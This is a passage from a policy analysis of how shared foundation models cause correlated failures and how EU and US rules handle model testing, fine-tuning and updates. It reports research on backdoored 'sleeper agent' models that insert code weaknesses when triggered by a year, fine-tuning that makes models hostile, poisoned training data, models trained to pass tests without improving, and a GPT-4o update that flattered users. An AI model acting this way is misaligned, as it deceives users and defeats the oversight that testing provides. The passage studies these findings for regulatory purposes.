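Random guessing may be the wrong comparison, however, because some questions are hard for everyone and some wrong answers are tempting. In *The Subjectivity of Monoculture*, Jo, Garg and Raghavan (2026) reanalysed the same two collections, adjusting for the difficulty of each question. Much of the excess agreement disappeared, and for some pairs of models it became slightly negative. But this correction can hide real similarity. When they analysed only OpenAI's models, the measured similarity vanished, because a question that all the models got wrong counted as hard.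 It reappeared as they added other companies' models.

The uncorrected figure is more useful to a regulator who wants to know how many patients could suffer at once, because the harm to patients is the same whether the models share a flaw or face the same hard case. The corrected figure matters for choosing a remedy, because switching to another supplier will not help if a case is hard for every model.

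Other studies suggest that the correlation between models depends heavily on which models and tasks are chosen. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) used models to judge other models' answers. The errors of leading models from different providers had a correlation of 0.42, where 0 means no relation and 1 a perfect match. This was about the same as the correlation among Google's Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between leading models and models with openly available weights was only 0.07. *Response drift across frontier large language models* (2026) found almost no correlation (0.12) between Claude and Gemini on 62 tasks, but an average of 0.90 within a group of other models.

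Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried to predict which pairs of models would fail together. They measured how much two models' answers to open-ended prompts had in common by compressing the texts together, as a computer compresses files. Across 38 models and ten unrelated tests, the least similar pairs had about half as much excess agreement on wrong answers as the most similar pairs. The relationship was modest, but a product maker could use such a measure without access to the models' weights.

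Different models can also treat the same group of people unfairly. Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona (2026), in *Monocultural Biases*, gave models from ten providers pairs of invented applicants and varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age. They tested each model before and after post-training, the later stage of training in which developers shape how it responds. Post-training made the models better at matching skills to jobs, but it also made their decisions more alike. The share of applicants whom every model rejected rose from 5.6% to 17.3%, and among the post-trained models it ranged from 12.2% to 21.7% depending on the demographic group. Bias against older applicants was the main reason for the gap between groups. On average, post-training cut older applicants' callback rate by 3.6%, a shift that someone auditing a single model might well dismiss.

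Comparing models two at a time can still understate how often many models fail together. Suppose three models each fail on half of all tasks, and every pair fails together on a quarter, as independence predicts. All three might fail together on a quarter of the tasks or on none, and the pairwise figures would be the same. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves this in general and tests it on 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 mathematics problems (5.2%), more than twice the rate that pairwise correlations predicted. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could plausibly be from 3% to 8%. A few may also reflect mistakes in the answer key, which would make every model look wrong.

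### Attacks and poisoned training data

Common-cause calculations assume that faults arise by accident, but an attacker can search for a weakness in a widely used model and exploit it in many products at once. Each product's filters and permissions affect whether the attack succeeds, so the same weakness might be harmless in the hiring tool and dangerous in the robot.

Attackers can also poison training data by planting misleading material in the public sources that developers collect. Using several models does not fully protect against this. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) points out that vendors train on overlapping public text and sometimes derive their models from common ones. It warns that poisoned shared data can affect several models and that some methods of evading one model's checks also work on others. Product makers rarely see the training data, so they are badly placed to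 detect poisoning. This is a strong reason to put some security duties on the developer.

### When sharing a model is safer

Sharing a model also has safety advantages. A developer can spread the cost of testing over all its customers, and one correction can improve every product that uses the model. If a thorough test costs €1 million, 100 customers would each pay €10,000 towards it, and few of them could afford it alone.

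Hedden and Raghavan (2026), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics*, argue that the usual objections to monoculture, in which many firms use the same algorithm, are weaker than they seem. If three people compete for two jobs, one will be left without a job whether or not the firms share an algorithm. If the rankings are random, each person has a one-in-three chance of being left out either way. They accept that separate algorithms can bring in more information, but argue that a single system combining them could do as well, if firms could build one. They also think discrimination may be easier to find and remove when results depend on one ranking instead of many.

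The point about detection applies well to a shared language model if someone checks individual uses as well as totals. The argument about jobs does not apply to triage, because another applicant usually gets the job when one loses it, but nobody gains when an assistant overlooks a sick infant. A fault shared by 100 hospitals can therefore increase the total harm as well as change who suffers it.

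Whether better testing outweighs the concentration of risk depends on how harm grows with the number of products that fail. Suppose 100 products share a model, and pooled testing cuts the chance of a shared fault from 1% to 0.1%. The expected number of faulty products falls from 1 to 0.1. If each faulty product does the same harm, sharing cuts the expected harm to a tenth, despite the 1-in-1,000 chance that all 100 fail.

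But simultaneous failures may do more harm than separate ones. If one hospital's triage breaks down, ambulances can go elsewhere, unless every hospital nearby has the same problem. Suppose that harm grows with the square of the number of faulty products, so that ten failures are a hundred times as bad as one. If 100 independent products each have a 1% chance of a fault, the average harm is 0.99 + 1² = 1.99 units (the variance in the number of faults plus the square of its mean). If all 100 share a model, the average harm is 10,000 times the model's chance of a fault. Sharing is then safer only if that chance is below 0.02%, about a fiftieth of the chance for each independent product.

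The harm from a fault also depends on how long it lasts, so sharing a model is more attractive when faults can be repaired quickly. Rented models are quicker to repair, but no repair can start until somebody recognises the fault, which may require combining reports from several makers.

A backup that does not depend on the model, such as the robot's separate scanner, also limits the damage. A second language model is a less reliable backup. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), when models answered a legal question wrongly, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3% of questions, compared with 90.5% for the best single model. At least one model answered correctly on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote gave no way to tell which one was right.

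In triage, a nurse who assesses patients before seeing the assistant's suggestion would be a more independent check than another model. Employers that use the same hiring tool could have people read a random sample of rejected applications. That would give some applicants another chance and might reveal a fault that every copy of the tool shares.

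## What tests of a model show about the products built on it

Testing a shared model once costs less than testing every product that contains it. A model test runs the model on prepared inputs, outside any product. A product test runs the finished product, with its instructions, data and filters, on the task its maker sells it for. McDermid, Jia and Habli (2025), in *Upstream and Downstream AI Safety*, describe two traditions behind these tests. Safety engineers usually work "downstream" and judge a self-driving car, for example, on particular roads in particular weather. Researchers who study the most advanced models work "upstream" and ask, for instance, whether a model would explain how to make a bomb. Researchers disagree about how much an upstream result reveals about a product.

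### "AI safety is not a model property"

In *AI safety is not a model property* (2024), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the best-known argument against relying on model tests. They argue that whether an output does harm depends on where and how somebody uses it, and that the model usually receives only the request, without the context that would show its purpose. They conclude that, with a few exceptions, nobody can determine whether a model is safe by examining the model alone.

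One of Narayanan and Kapoor's examples is phishing, a type of email fraud. A phishing email may only remind someone of a deadline and ask them to open an attachment. The danger is in the attachment, which the model never sees. A developer could reliably stop its model from writing such emails only by stopping it from writing emails at all. Narayanan and Kapoor would rely mainly on email scanners and lists of blocked websites. They would still have outsiders try the strongest attacks a model makes possible, to give defenders early warning. They would not leave this to developers, who have little reason to look for attacks they cannot prevent.

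The argument is persuasive for phishing, but Narayanan and Kapoor claim less than their title suggests. They write mainly about misuse and think the argument applies less strongly to accidents and bias. They also set aside people's overreliance on flawed models for medical or legal advice, where they think studying the models makes sense. A triage assistant that drops the rule about infants is much closer to that problem than to phishing. The model has the rule and the patient's age, with nothing hidden from it, and still gets the answer wrong.

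Engler (2022), in *To Regulate General Purpose AI, Make the Model Move*, applied similar reasoning to ordinary commercial products. The Council of the EU was then proposing accuracy and risk management requirements for general-purpose models. Engler replied that a developer can improve its model in general but cannot guarantee that it will be effective and unbiased in every use, because one language model might search legal documents, grade essays and detect abusive comments. Good model design also cannot determine whether anyone should build a particular product.

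A calculation with invented numbers supports Engler. Suppose a developer finds that its model drops a rule from 2% of forty-rule lists. One medical company splits its forty rules into eight lists of five, and the model drops a rule from only 0.1% of these. Another company's assistant sends the full list to the model at each of ten steps, and any omission spoils the result. If the errors are independent, the share of patients affected is:

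Eight short lists: 1 − 0.999^8 = 0.8%

Ten steps with the full list: 1 − 0.98^10 = 18%

The developer's figure of 2% is accurate, but it is not the failure rate of either assistant. It is still useful to both companies because it gives them a reason to shorten their lists or add a check. A bad result in a model test is a warning to everyone whose product relies on the same ability, but a good result is weaker evidence because a product may use the model for something the developer never tested.

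### Regulating uses instead of models

Several writers conclude that the law should regulate what people do with models. According to Ball and Ramakrishnan, supporters think this approach protects innovation because developers can experiment without needing licences or following detailed technical standards. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (Howard, 2023) compares a general-purpose model to a computer or a pen, whose maker cannot ensure that nobody will do harm with it. Howard would regulate high-risk applications and require companies to disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. Howard also fears that licensing would leave full access to the strongest models with a few companies, which could become more powerful than the governments that regulate them.

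*Why Context, Not Compute, Is the Key to AI Governance*, a Tech Policy Press article, argues that size is a poor guide to harm because a small model in a sensitive setting can do as much harm as a large one, or more. The robot controller, which runs a small downloaded model beside a moving arm, is a good example. Howell (2026) takes a more moderate position in *Should We Regulate Frontier AI or the Sectors Using It?* Howell thinks that managing risks in the industries that use AI matters as much as managing those of the most advanced models, and that developers cannot manage these risks alone.

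Howard's case depends partly on the claim that developing a model cannot be harmful, because a model only calculates numbers until somebody uses it. The incidents of summer 2026 make this claim hard to defend. In *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process*, MacCarthy and Beier (2026) stress that the models involved were still in research and testing and the public had no access to them. Howard could reasonably reply that running a model in a test is already a use, but a law on uses would then have to cover developers' own experiments, which comes close to regulating development.

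Tests of finished products face a similar objection. Stoica (2026), in *We don't imprison humans preemptively based on the capability to commit crime*, argues that no pre-release test can anticipate every task, tool and context, including tools that do not exist yet, and applies this criticism to the EU's conformity assessments. Stoica would keep early tests as a baseline but put most of the effort into continuous, independent assessment of what AI systems do in use. Stoica has a commercial interest in this proposal as a co-founder of Arena, a company that evaluates AI models. The objection to pre-release tests is strong for an agent that chooses its own tools, but weaker for a robot controller that can only output "person" or "no person". Monitoring also starts only after patients or workers are exposed to the system.

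In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, published in November 2026, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan expect AI to keep improving quickly and highly capable models to remain widely available. They therefore want a "broad portfolio of defenses", in which alignment (training a model to behave as intended) is only one part. They call resilience (society's ability to withstand and recover from harm) the most neglected part and want to make it central. For the robot, this approach would mean valuing the separate scanner that stops the arm at least as highly as the model's test score.

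### What product makers cannot see or remove

The opposing argument is that some faults come from training, which product makers do not control. In late 2023 Germany, France and Italy proposed exempting foundation models from binding rules in the AI Act. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on large-scale risks from technology, objected in *Protect the EU AI Act* that a developer's choices of data and design affect safety in every product built on the model. It called foundation models a "single failure point" and argued that nobody could trace or reduce their flaws if product makers bore the whole burden.

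Product makers can reduce some effects of a model's bias, so the Future of Life Institute went too far when it also wrote that biased training data will increase discriminatory outputs whatever product makers do. The hiring tool's maker can delete names and birth dates before the model reads an application, and can check whether otherwise identical applicants get the same score. But it cannot easily delete every clue, since a graduation date or a first job also reveals a person's age. Bone and colleagues' finding that post-training lowered callbacks for older applicants supports the more modest claim that developers' choices can introduce similar biases into many products.

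The Center for AI Policy's *Broadening AI Regulation* lists other dangers that a regulator for a single industry would miss, including misuse across many fields and AI systems that evade control. Williams, Schuett and Anderljung (2025) point out in *On Regulating Downstream AI Developers* that companies that modify a model may also lack the access they need to find the risks they have added.

Engler proposed requiring developers to give the model itself, with documentation of its training, to anyone who builds a high-risk product on it. The product maker could then probe and alter the model and test it as often as it liked. Engler argued that fees for API access discourage thorough testing, but this argument is less convincing for text today. If one patient's description and the forty rules total 2,000 tokens, running 1,000 patients ten times each uses 20 million tokens, which would cost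 $100 at an illustrative price of $5 per million. Each company that received the weights would also be another place somebody could steal them from.

A company that has a model's weights can still miss a fault. *Sleeper Agents* (Hubinger, Denison et al., 2024) describes models trained to write secure code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert weaknesses when it gave 2024. Further safety training often failed to remove this behaviour. A product maker that tested only with the year 2023 would have found nothing wrong. The researchers planted the fault, so the experiment does not show how common such faults are. A developer's tests could also miss one, but the developer can at least search its training data for the cause.

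Rare faults are also hard for a single product maker to find. Suppose a model makes a certain error in 1 of every 2,000 cases, and a maker tests its product on 1,000. The chance that it sees no error at all is:

0.9995^1000 = 61%

Another 30% of makers would see exactly one error and might dismiss it as an oddity. If 100 makers each ran 1,000 tests, they would see about 50 errors in total, but most would see none. A developer that ran 100,000 suitable tests would see about 50 errors itself and would almost certainly notice the pattern. This is a strong argument for model tests, as long as the developer tries the kind of input that causes the error.

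In *AI safety is sometimes a model property* (2024), a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor, O'Keefe argues that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system or the setting, so blanket statements either way are unhelpful. That seems right, but it leaves open how to decide in a particular case, and experiments give some guidance on that.

### The same model with and without extra software

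Microsoft's work on medical diagnosis shows how much the software around a model can change its results. In *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models*, Nori, Daswani and colleagues (2025) turned 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* into simulated consultations. The model being tested starts with a few sentences about a patient and can ask questions, order tests or give a final diagnosis. A second model has the full case file and reveals only what the first requests. A third grades the diagnosis, and the researchers add up the estimated cost of the visits and tests.

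The researchers first ran each model with a short prompt that explained how to ask questions and order tests. They then added their own software, MAI-DxO, which has one model play a panel of five doctors. One doctor ranks the likely diseases, another chooses tests, and a third looks for evidence against the leading diagnosis. A fourth objects to expensive tests that would reveal little, and the fifth checks the panel's work for errors.

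| Who made the diagnosis | Correct | Average cost per case |
|---|---|---|
| Experienced physicians | 20% | $2,963 |
| GPT-4o with a short prompt | 49.3% | $2,745 |
| o3 with a short prompt | 78.6% | $7,850 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, cheaper setting | 79.9% | $2,397 |
| o3 with MAI-DxO, most accurate setting | 85.5% | $7,184 |

In its cheaper setting, the software raised the accuracy of o3, an OpenAI model, by only 1.3 percentage points, or four cases out of 304. But it cut the cost by about 70%, mostly by ordering fewer or cheaper tests. Anyone who had measured only o3's accuracy would have predicted the product's accuracy quite well but missed the difference in testing, which matters to patients because a needless biopsy can hurt them.

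The choice of model affected accuracy more than the software did. Replacing GPT-4o with o3 added 29 points, while the software added at most 7 points to o3. Nori and colleagues found that the software added an average of 11 points across models from several companies, so some other models must have gained much more than o3 did. Testing the software with one model is therefore a poor guide to how much it will improve another.

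Microsoft published newer results for its AI diagnostic system in *Science* in October 2026. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) reports that the system was right in 83% of the complex cases and 80% of a separate set from emergency departments. Begeek's *DxO* (2026) reports that performance depended heavily on the underlying model and that the software around it brought limited gains in emergency cases. For a triage assistant, the choice of model may therefore matter more than the software around it.

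Even the results for a model "alone" depend on the short prompt the researchers wrote. A developer that publishes a test score should also publish the prompt, because without it product makers cannot tell how closely the test resembles their own use.

Microsoft's simulation did not establish what would happen to patients, and the company plans a hospital study to compare the system's advice with doctors' decisions. An older product shows why testing in hospitals matters. *AI as Normal Technology* (Narayanan and Kapoor, Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025) discusses software for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, from Epic, a company that makes hospital record systems. The software seemed accurate in internal validation but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals.

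### Fine-tuning can change more than the task

A developer's tests measure the model before anyone fine-tunes it. In *Emergent Misalignment*, Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answered programming requests with insecure code without mentioning the flaws. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming. On eight questions chosen to show the effect, the fine-tuned model gave harmful or hostile answers about 20% of the time, while the original model gave none. On a larger set of questions fixed in advance, the rate was about 6%.

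The effect disappeared when the training examples contained equally insecure code but the users had asked for it for a computer-security class, so the insecure code alone cannot explain the change. The model seems to have learned something more general from examples in which an assistant quietly harmed the person it was helping.

Turner, Soligo and colleagues (*Model Organisms for Emergent Misalignment*, 2025) got similar results by training models on bad medical advice. The models gave harmful answers to unrelated questions up to 40% of the time. This is closer to the triage example, though a hospital's records are not deliberately bad and would probably have a much smaller effect. But Qi, Zeng and colleagues (*Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety, Even When Users Do Not Intend To!*, 2023) found that even fine-tuning on common, harmless datasets made models more willing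 to comply with dangerous requests, though less so than training on harmful examples.

These results show a gap between the two types of test. The developer tested the model before the medical company changed it, and the company may test only triage afterwards. If fine-tuning has made the assistant give dangerous answers when a nurse asks about something else, neither test will reveal it. The company could close much of this gap by rerunning the developer's general safety tests on the fine-tuned model, if the developer shares them.

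The damage may be easy to repair once somebody finds it. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI researchers restored a model's good behaviour by fine-tuning it on a few hundred good examples. They also found a pattern of activity inside the model that predicted the bad behaviour. A company that rents a model through an API usually cannot check for such a pattern, so the developer would have to.

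### How far good training carries over

If the effects of bad training can spread beyond its subject, those of good training might too, which would let a developer improve products it has never seen. Anthropic tested this on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov and colleagues, 2026). Training a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas reduced the model's own misbehaviour almost to zero in a test based on fictional dilemmas. Training on documents about Anthropic's principles for Claude, and on stories about AIs that behave well, also helped.

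Training the model directly on situations like those in the test improved its score, but the model did no better in separate audits. This is a serious problem for certifying models, because a developer could raise a model's score by training it for the test without making any product safer. A regulator could reduce the problem by keeping some test cases secret and replacing them regularly.

In December 2026, Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts (Lindsey, 2026, *Interpretability team priorities update*). The experiments also concerned ethical conduct, so they offer little evidence that a model trained to behave well will follow forty hospital rules more reliably.

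### Matching the test to the hazard

The example products show which hazards each type of test can find.

| Hazard | What a model test can find | What a product test can find |
|---|---|---|
| A user asks for help with making a weapon | Whether the model gives useful help | Whether this product's filters block the request |
| The robot controller misses workers in a cold store | Little, unless the developer has suitable images | How often it misses them in that cold store |
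| Tired nurses accept wrong suggestions | How often the suggestions are wrong | How often nurses correct them, if real nurses take part |
| The hiring tool ranks older applicants lower | Whether changing a graduation date changes the model's rating | Whether the tool does this with its own instructions and real vacancies |
| The triage assistant drops one rule from a long list | How the error rate rises with the length of the list | Whether the assistant's own checks catch the error |
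| A fraudster writes a phishing email with an office assistant | Whether the model writes persuasive emails | Little, because the request looks ordinary |

Tests for help with weapons should mainly be run on the model itself, because a filter in one product has no effect on the same model in another, and anyone who downloads the weights can leave the filter out. The cases of the cold store and the tired nurses mainly need product tests in realistic conditions. For phishing, neither kind of test replaces a good email scanner.

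Age bias and dropped rules require tests of both the model and the product. For dropped rules, the developer could measure how often the model omits one when given 5, 10, 20 and 40 rules. The medical company could use those figures to decide how many rules to give the model, then test the finished assistant on its own patient descriptions. If the assistant does worse than expected from those figures, running the same cases and instructions through the original model would show whether fine-tuning is the cause. If the original drops the rule just as often, other companies' products that give the model long lists of rules probably have the same fault.

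## What happens to a certificate when the model changes

A product certificate describes a fixed design, but the developer of a rented model can update, replace or withdraw it while the product is in use. The product maker may notice only when the product starts to behave differently.

EU law can treat the same update in two ways. Under guidelines from the European Commission (2025), nothing a developer does to its own model after the first large training run creates a new model. The developer has to keep the model's documentation current and, if the model poses systemic risk, keep assessing that risk. But under the rules for high-risk products, the update may turn the triage assistant into a new system that needs a new assessment. The company that receives the update can therefore have more legal work to do than the company that made it.

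### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, which about 500 million people used each week. The updated model flattered users, praised their poor ideas, and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI began restoring the previous version on 28 April and finished about a day later.

OpenAI had tested the update before releasing it. In an explanation published on 2 May, the company said it had combined several changes that each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on answers users had marked with a thumbs-up. Its standard tests and a trial with a small share of users both gave good results. Some expert testers felt the model's manner was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for flattery and released the update anyway.

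Companies that used a dated version of GPT-4o through the API kept the same model. A product that automatically followed the ChatGPT version would have behaved differently within days and then changed back, without its maker changing any code.

### One update in the triage assistant

Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, a paper for the Brussels think tank CERRE, explains that a high-risk system counts as new after a substantial modification, so it needs a new conformity assessment. Under the AI Act, a change made after sale is a substantial modification if the provider did not foresee or plan it in the first conformity assessment and it either affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements or alters its intended purpose. Under general EU guidance on product rules, the maker does not have to repeat tests on aspects that the change does not affect.

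Suppose the high-risk duties already apply and the medical company rents a date-stamped version of the model. In March the developer releases a new version and says it will switch off the old one in September. The release notes report better results in mathematics and programming but do not mention long lists of rules. The company's engineers run both versions on 1,000 patient descriptions, 100 of which concern infants. The figures are invented.

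| Result | Old version | New version |
|---|---|---|
| Correct urgency level, out of 1,000 patients | 930 | 950 |
| Rule about infants dropped, out of 100 infants | 1 | 6 |

The new version is better on average but seems worse for infants. By chance, seven failures would split at least this unevenly about one time in eight, so the engineers write 900 more infant cases. Across all 1,000 infant cases, the old version drops the rule 10 times and the new one 60 times, a difference far too large to be chance.

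The assistant's purpose is the same, so the company has to decide whether the update affects compliance and whether the first assessment covered it. The new version drops the rule for 6% of infants, which clearly bears on the Act's accuracy requirement. If the first assessment did not provide for a new model, a notified body must reassess the assistant before the company switches models. If the assessment allowed new versions that drop the rule for at most 1% of infants, this version does not qualify. The company could split the list of rules and test again, try another model or apply for reassessment, and it has until September.

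The company makes this decision itself, and no authority has to confirm it at the time. If its engineers had measured only overall accuracy, they would have seen an improvement and might have recorded the update as routine maintenance.

The position is less clear if the assistant automatically follows the newest version of the model. Article 25 makes a third party that substantially modifies a high-risk system its new provider. A literal reading could make the model developer the provider of a triage assistant it did not know existed. The developer would reply that it changed only its own model and that the medical company chose to follow every update. That reply is convincing if the developer also offered a dated version, but much weaker if it altered a version it had promised to keep fixed.

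Changing the model can also end the exemption for older products, because the exemption lasts only until a product's design changes significantly. The Act's recitals treat a significant change as equivalent in substance to a substantial modification. The maker of an exempt product therefore has a reason to keep an old model even when a newer one is safer.

### Swapped models, linked systems and drifting assistants

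In Schnurr's first case, a retailer buys a tool that ranks applicants for entry-level shop jobs. The personnel department later uses it to evaluate existing employees for promotion, gives it attendance and performance records, and adds a feature that analyses applicants' videos. Schnurr considers these changes likely to be a substantial modification if they were not anticipated in the first assessment.

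The case is harder to classify if only one thing changes. The retailer might use the tool for all its vacancies, retrain it on the past year's applications, or lower the cut-off for the shortlist in the vendor's settings. The vendor might also replace the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version that significantly changes the tool's accuracy. Schnurr concludes that the classification of the new model depends on what the first assessment anticipated, which gives vendors a strategic choice about how broadly to write that assessment.

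For a hiring tool, the vendor carries out that assessment alone. It could avoid most reassessments by writing that it plans to use "any later version of the model". A regulator should accept such a plan only if it states which tests a new version must pass and with what results. Otherwise the vendor has foreseen that the model will change but has not assessed any of the consequences.

Schnurr's second case shows how an update can cause trouble in a product that nobody has changed. A hospital connects four AI systems from different vendors. System A estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and System B uses the estimate to advise on anaesthetic doses. System C monitors patients on the ward and sets its alarms to go off sooner for those A rated high-risk. System D uses C's output to help allocate beds.

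A's vendor then recalibrates it on newer patient data, as its approved plan allows, and A becomes more accurate for elderly patients. But B's and C's vendors tested their systems with the old ratings. If A used to rate 200 of every 1,000 patients as high-risk and now rates 120, C will wait longer before raising an alarm for the 80 no longer rated high-risk. The longer wait may be right for many of them, but nobody has tested it.

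None of the vendors has necessarily made a substantial modification, so the law may not require any of them to reassess its system. Schnurr also finds that the Act barely covers how companies in the chain should tell one another about changes. The hospital connected the systems, so it is in the best position to act. It could run past patients' data through all four before accepting an update to any of them.

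In the third case, a company licenses a general-purpose assistant for all its staff. Building a CV-ranking tool on the assistant would make the company the provider of a high-risk system, but its personnel staff still rank applicants themselves. They start by asking the assistant to summarise CVs, and later ask it to compare candidates' skills. Its use gradually moves towards recruitment without anyone deciding that it should. The assistant has never had a conformity assessment, so there is none to compare the new use with.

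Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary employers into providers. A workable threshold might be regular use of the assistant to score or rank candidates. A summary leaves more of the judgement to the reader, although one that omits a qualification can also lose someone a job. An update that lets the assistant plan and use tools makes the problem worse, because the assistant might start sorting applicants on its own when asked to fill a vacancy. The Act's rule on changes of purpose does not fit this case, since nobody chose the new purpose.

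Schnurr would generally leave routine updates outside the rules on substantial modification, but suggests that regulators consider periodic checks on whether small updates have added up to a large one. CERRE's members include Apple and Microsoft, which supported or contributed to the series of papers and would benefit from lenient rules on updates, but the periodic checks would guard against too much leniency. For example, a 1% failure rate for infants would rise to 3.5% after five updates that each added half a percentage point, even if no single update looked serious. Comparing each new version with the one originally assessed, as well as with its predecessor, would reveal the trend.

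### Change control plans

In the United States, device makers can use a change control plan to get the FDA's approval for some changes in advance. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024), reissued in August 2025, recommends that the plan describe the specific changes the maker intends to make, set out a protocol for developing, testing and introducing them, and assess their benefits and risks.

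The FDA reviews the plan with the device. The FDA webinar *Final Guidance* (2025) explains that a maker can then introduce a change listed in the plan without a new application if it follows the protocol and the changed device meets the performance criteria. A change that fails either condition usually needs a new application. The plan is optional and applies only to the version of the device that the FDA authorised with it.

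A maker can readily write such a plan for its own fine-tuning. The protocol's four subjects show why a rented model is more difficult.

| Subject of the protocol | The medical company fine-tunes the model again | The developer releases a new version |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The company knows its hospital records | The company knows little about the new training data |
| Retraining | The company chooses the method | The developer chooses it and may keep it secret |
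| Performance tests | The company can run them | The company can run them |
| Introducing the update | The company decides when | The company decides only while the old version remains available |

The medical company could still write a plan based on results. The plan might propose adopting a later version from the same developer if the assistant drops the rule about infants in at most 1% of 1,000 cases and does no worse than before on any other important rule. The FDA could object that "the developer's next version" isn't a specific change. That objection is weaker for an assistant that can only choose one of five urgency levels, because tests can cover most of what it does, and much stronger for one that writes free-text advice, because a new model may make errors the old tests don't cover.

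No such plan can cover an update that reaches patients before the maker has tested it. The maker therefore needs to control when the model changes, even if it can't control how the model changes.

EU law also allows for planned changes, since a change foreseen in the first assessment is not a substantial modification. For systems that keep learning after sale, the Act expressly excludes changes that the provider has determined in advance and documented from counting as substantial modifications. A company that sells the assistant in both markets could reuse much of the same test plan.

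### The one-third rule

Product makers and other companies also modify models. Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies a model becomes the provider of the modified model only if the change significantly affects the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative threshold is a modification that uses more than one third of the computation used to train the original model. The Commission's *General FAQ* notes that the guidelines are not binding, though the Commission will base its enforcement on them.

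Suppose the medical company fine-tunes the model with 70 billion parameters from the earlier estimate, whose original training took 6.3 × 10^24 operations. The company uses 50,000 hospital records of 1,000 tokens each, or 50 million tokens, and goes through them once:

One third of the original training: 2.1 × 10^24 operations

Fine-tuning: 6 × (70 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^6) = 2.1 × 10^19

The threshold is 100,000 times higher than the company's total. To reach it, the company would need five billion records of the same length.

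If the modifier does not know the original model's training compute and cannot estimate it, the European Commission substitutes a third of the relevant legal threshold. That is about 3.3 × 10^24 operations for a model with systemic risk and 3.3 × 10^22 for any other general-purpose model. For the 70-billion-parameter model, the substitute is about 63 times lower than a third of the actual training compute, so customers can become providers after less modification if the developer keeps that figure secret. The hospital fine-tuning would still be far below the substitute threshold.

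Fine-tuning is cheap because it uses much less data than the original training. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* found that the one-time cost of improving a finished model was always below 10% of the cost of the original training, and often below 0.1%. Yet Williams and colleagues report that most of these methods improved test results by more than a fivefold increase in training computation would have done. The one-third rule therefore measures how much computation a change used, which is a poor guide to how much the model's behaviour changed. The experiments in which a few thousand examples made a model hostile also support this.

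The Commission defends a relative threshold because fine-tuning on the same data takes more computation for a larger model, so a fixed threshold would treat small and large models unequally. It expects few companies to reach the threshold today. A company that does must document only its own changes and data, unless the original model poses systemic risk, in which case the company takes on the full systemic-risk duties.

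The rule is easy to apply, and a company below its threshold may still have duties as a product maker. The medical company has to test its assistant anyway. The gap is wider for a firm that fine-tunes a model on medical text and publishes the weights without making a product. The firm is far below the threshold and has no product to certify, but a dozen device makers might use its model, along with any fault it introduced. Long chains of fine-tuning widen the gap further. If each of 40 companies in a chain used 1% of the original computation, together they would use 40%, but none would have become a provider.

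*The regulation of fine-tuning*, by Hacker and Holweg, proposes combining a computation threshold with a review of whether the change creates or increases a risk. This would cover more of the changes that matter, but companies would find it harder to predict the result. The paper also recommends keeping a copy of the original model so that investigators can compare it with the changed one after a harmful output.

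### Options for regulating modifiers

Williams and colleagues compare three ways a government could deal with downstream developers, their term for companies that modify models. It could regulate these companies directly, make the original developers reduce the risks of modification, or rely on existing liability law and voluntary guidance.

Direct regulation would let an authority act against the company that made a model more dangerous. But there are thousands of such companies, many of them small, and Williams and colleagues worry that compliance costs could drive start-ups out of the market.

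Rules for the original developers would cover far fewer companies, many of which already monitor customers or restrict fine-tuning. A developer could also test how its model behaves after typical modifications and leave a safety margin. The main weakness is that monitoring and restrictions don't work for downloaded weights. Strict duties might also lead developers to forbid useful modifications or collect too much information about their customers.

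Voluntary guidance is quick to introduce and lets a government try out rules before making them compulsory, but careless companies can ignore it. Liability law applies to risks that nobody foresaw, but only after someone has suffered harm, and the victim may struggle to prove who caused it.

Williams and colleagues recommend issuing guidance at once and including the risks of modification in any rules for the original developers. Governments would monitor incidents to see whether modifiers need duties too. If so, the duties would apply first to companies that modify a regulated model and either knowingly weaken its safeguards or have other reasons to think they have created an unacceptable risk. These companies would have to register and show that the risk is acceptable.

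This addresses deliberate removal of safeguards better than the one-third rule does, because a company can remove them with very little computation. It helps less with the triage assistant, because if fine-tuning makes the assistant more likely to drop a rule, the medical company has not knowingly weakened anything and may have no reason to suspect a problem until it tests the product.

### Version pinning, notice and retesting

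Version pinning, which ties a product to one dated version of a model, keeps the certificate accurate and would have protected a product from the GPT-4o update. The contract should also stop the developer from sending some of the product's requests to a newer version for comparison, a common way to test updates. Schnurr notes that the Act is unclear on whether such a trial counts as research or as the use of a modified system.

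Pinning delays repairs as well as new faults. If 100 products use a version that drops rules and the developer corrects it, products that follow the latest version improve at once, but pinned products don't get the correction until their makers have tested it. A robot controller with downloaded weights stays pinned for as long as its maker likes, but it gets a correction only if the maker installs one. Regulators could reduce the delay by letting makers adopt a repair for a known safety fault after a shorter set of tests and run the full tests later.

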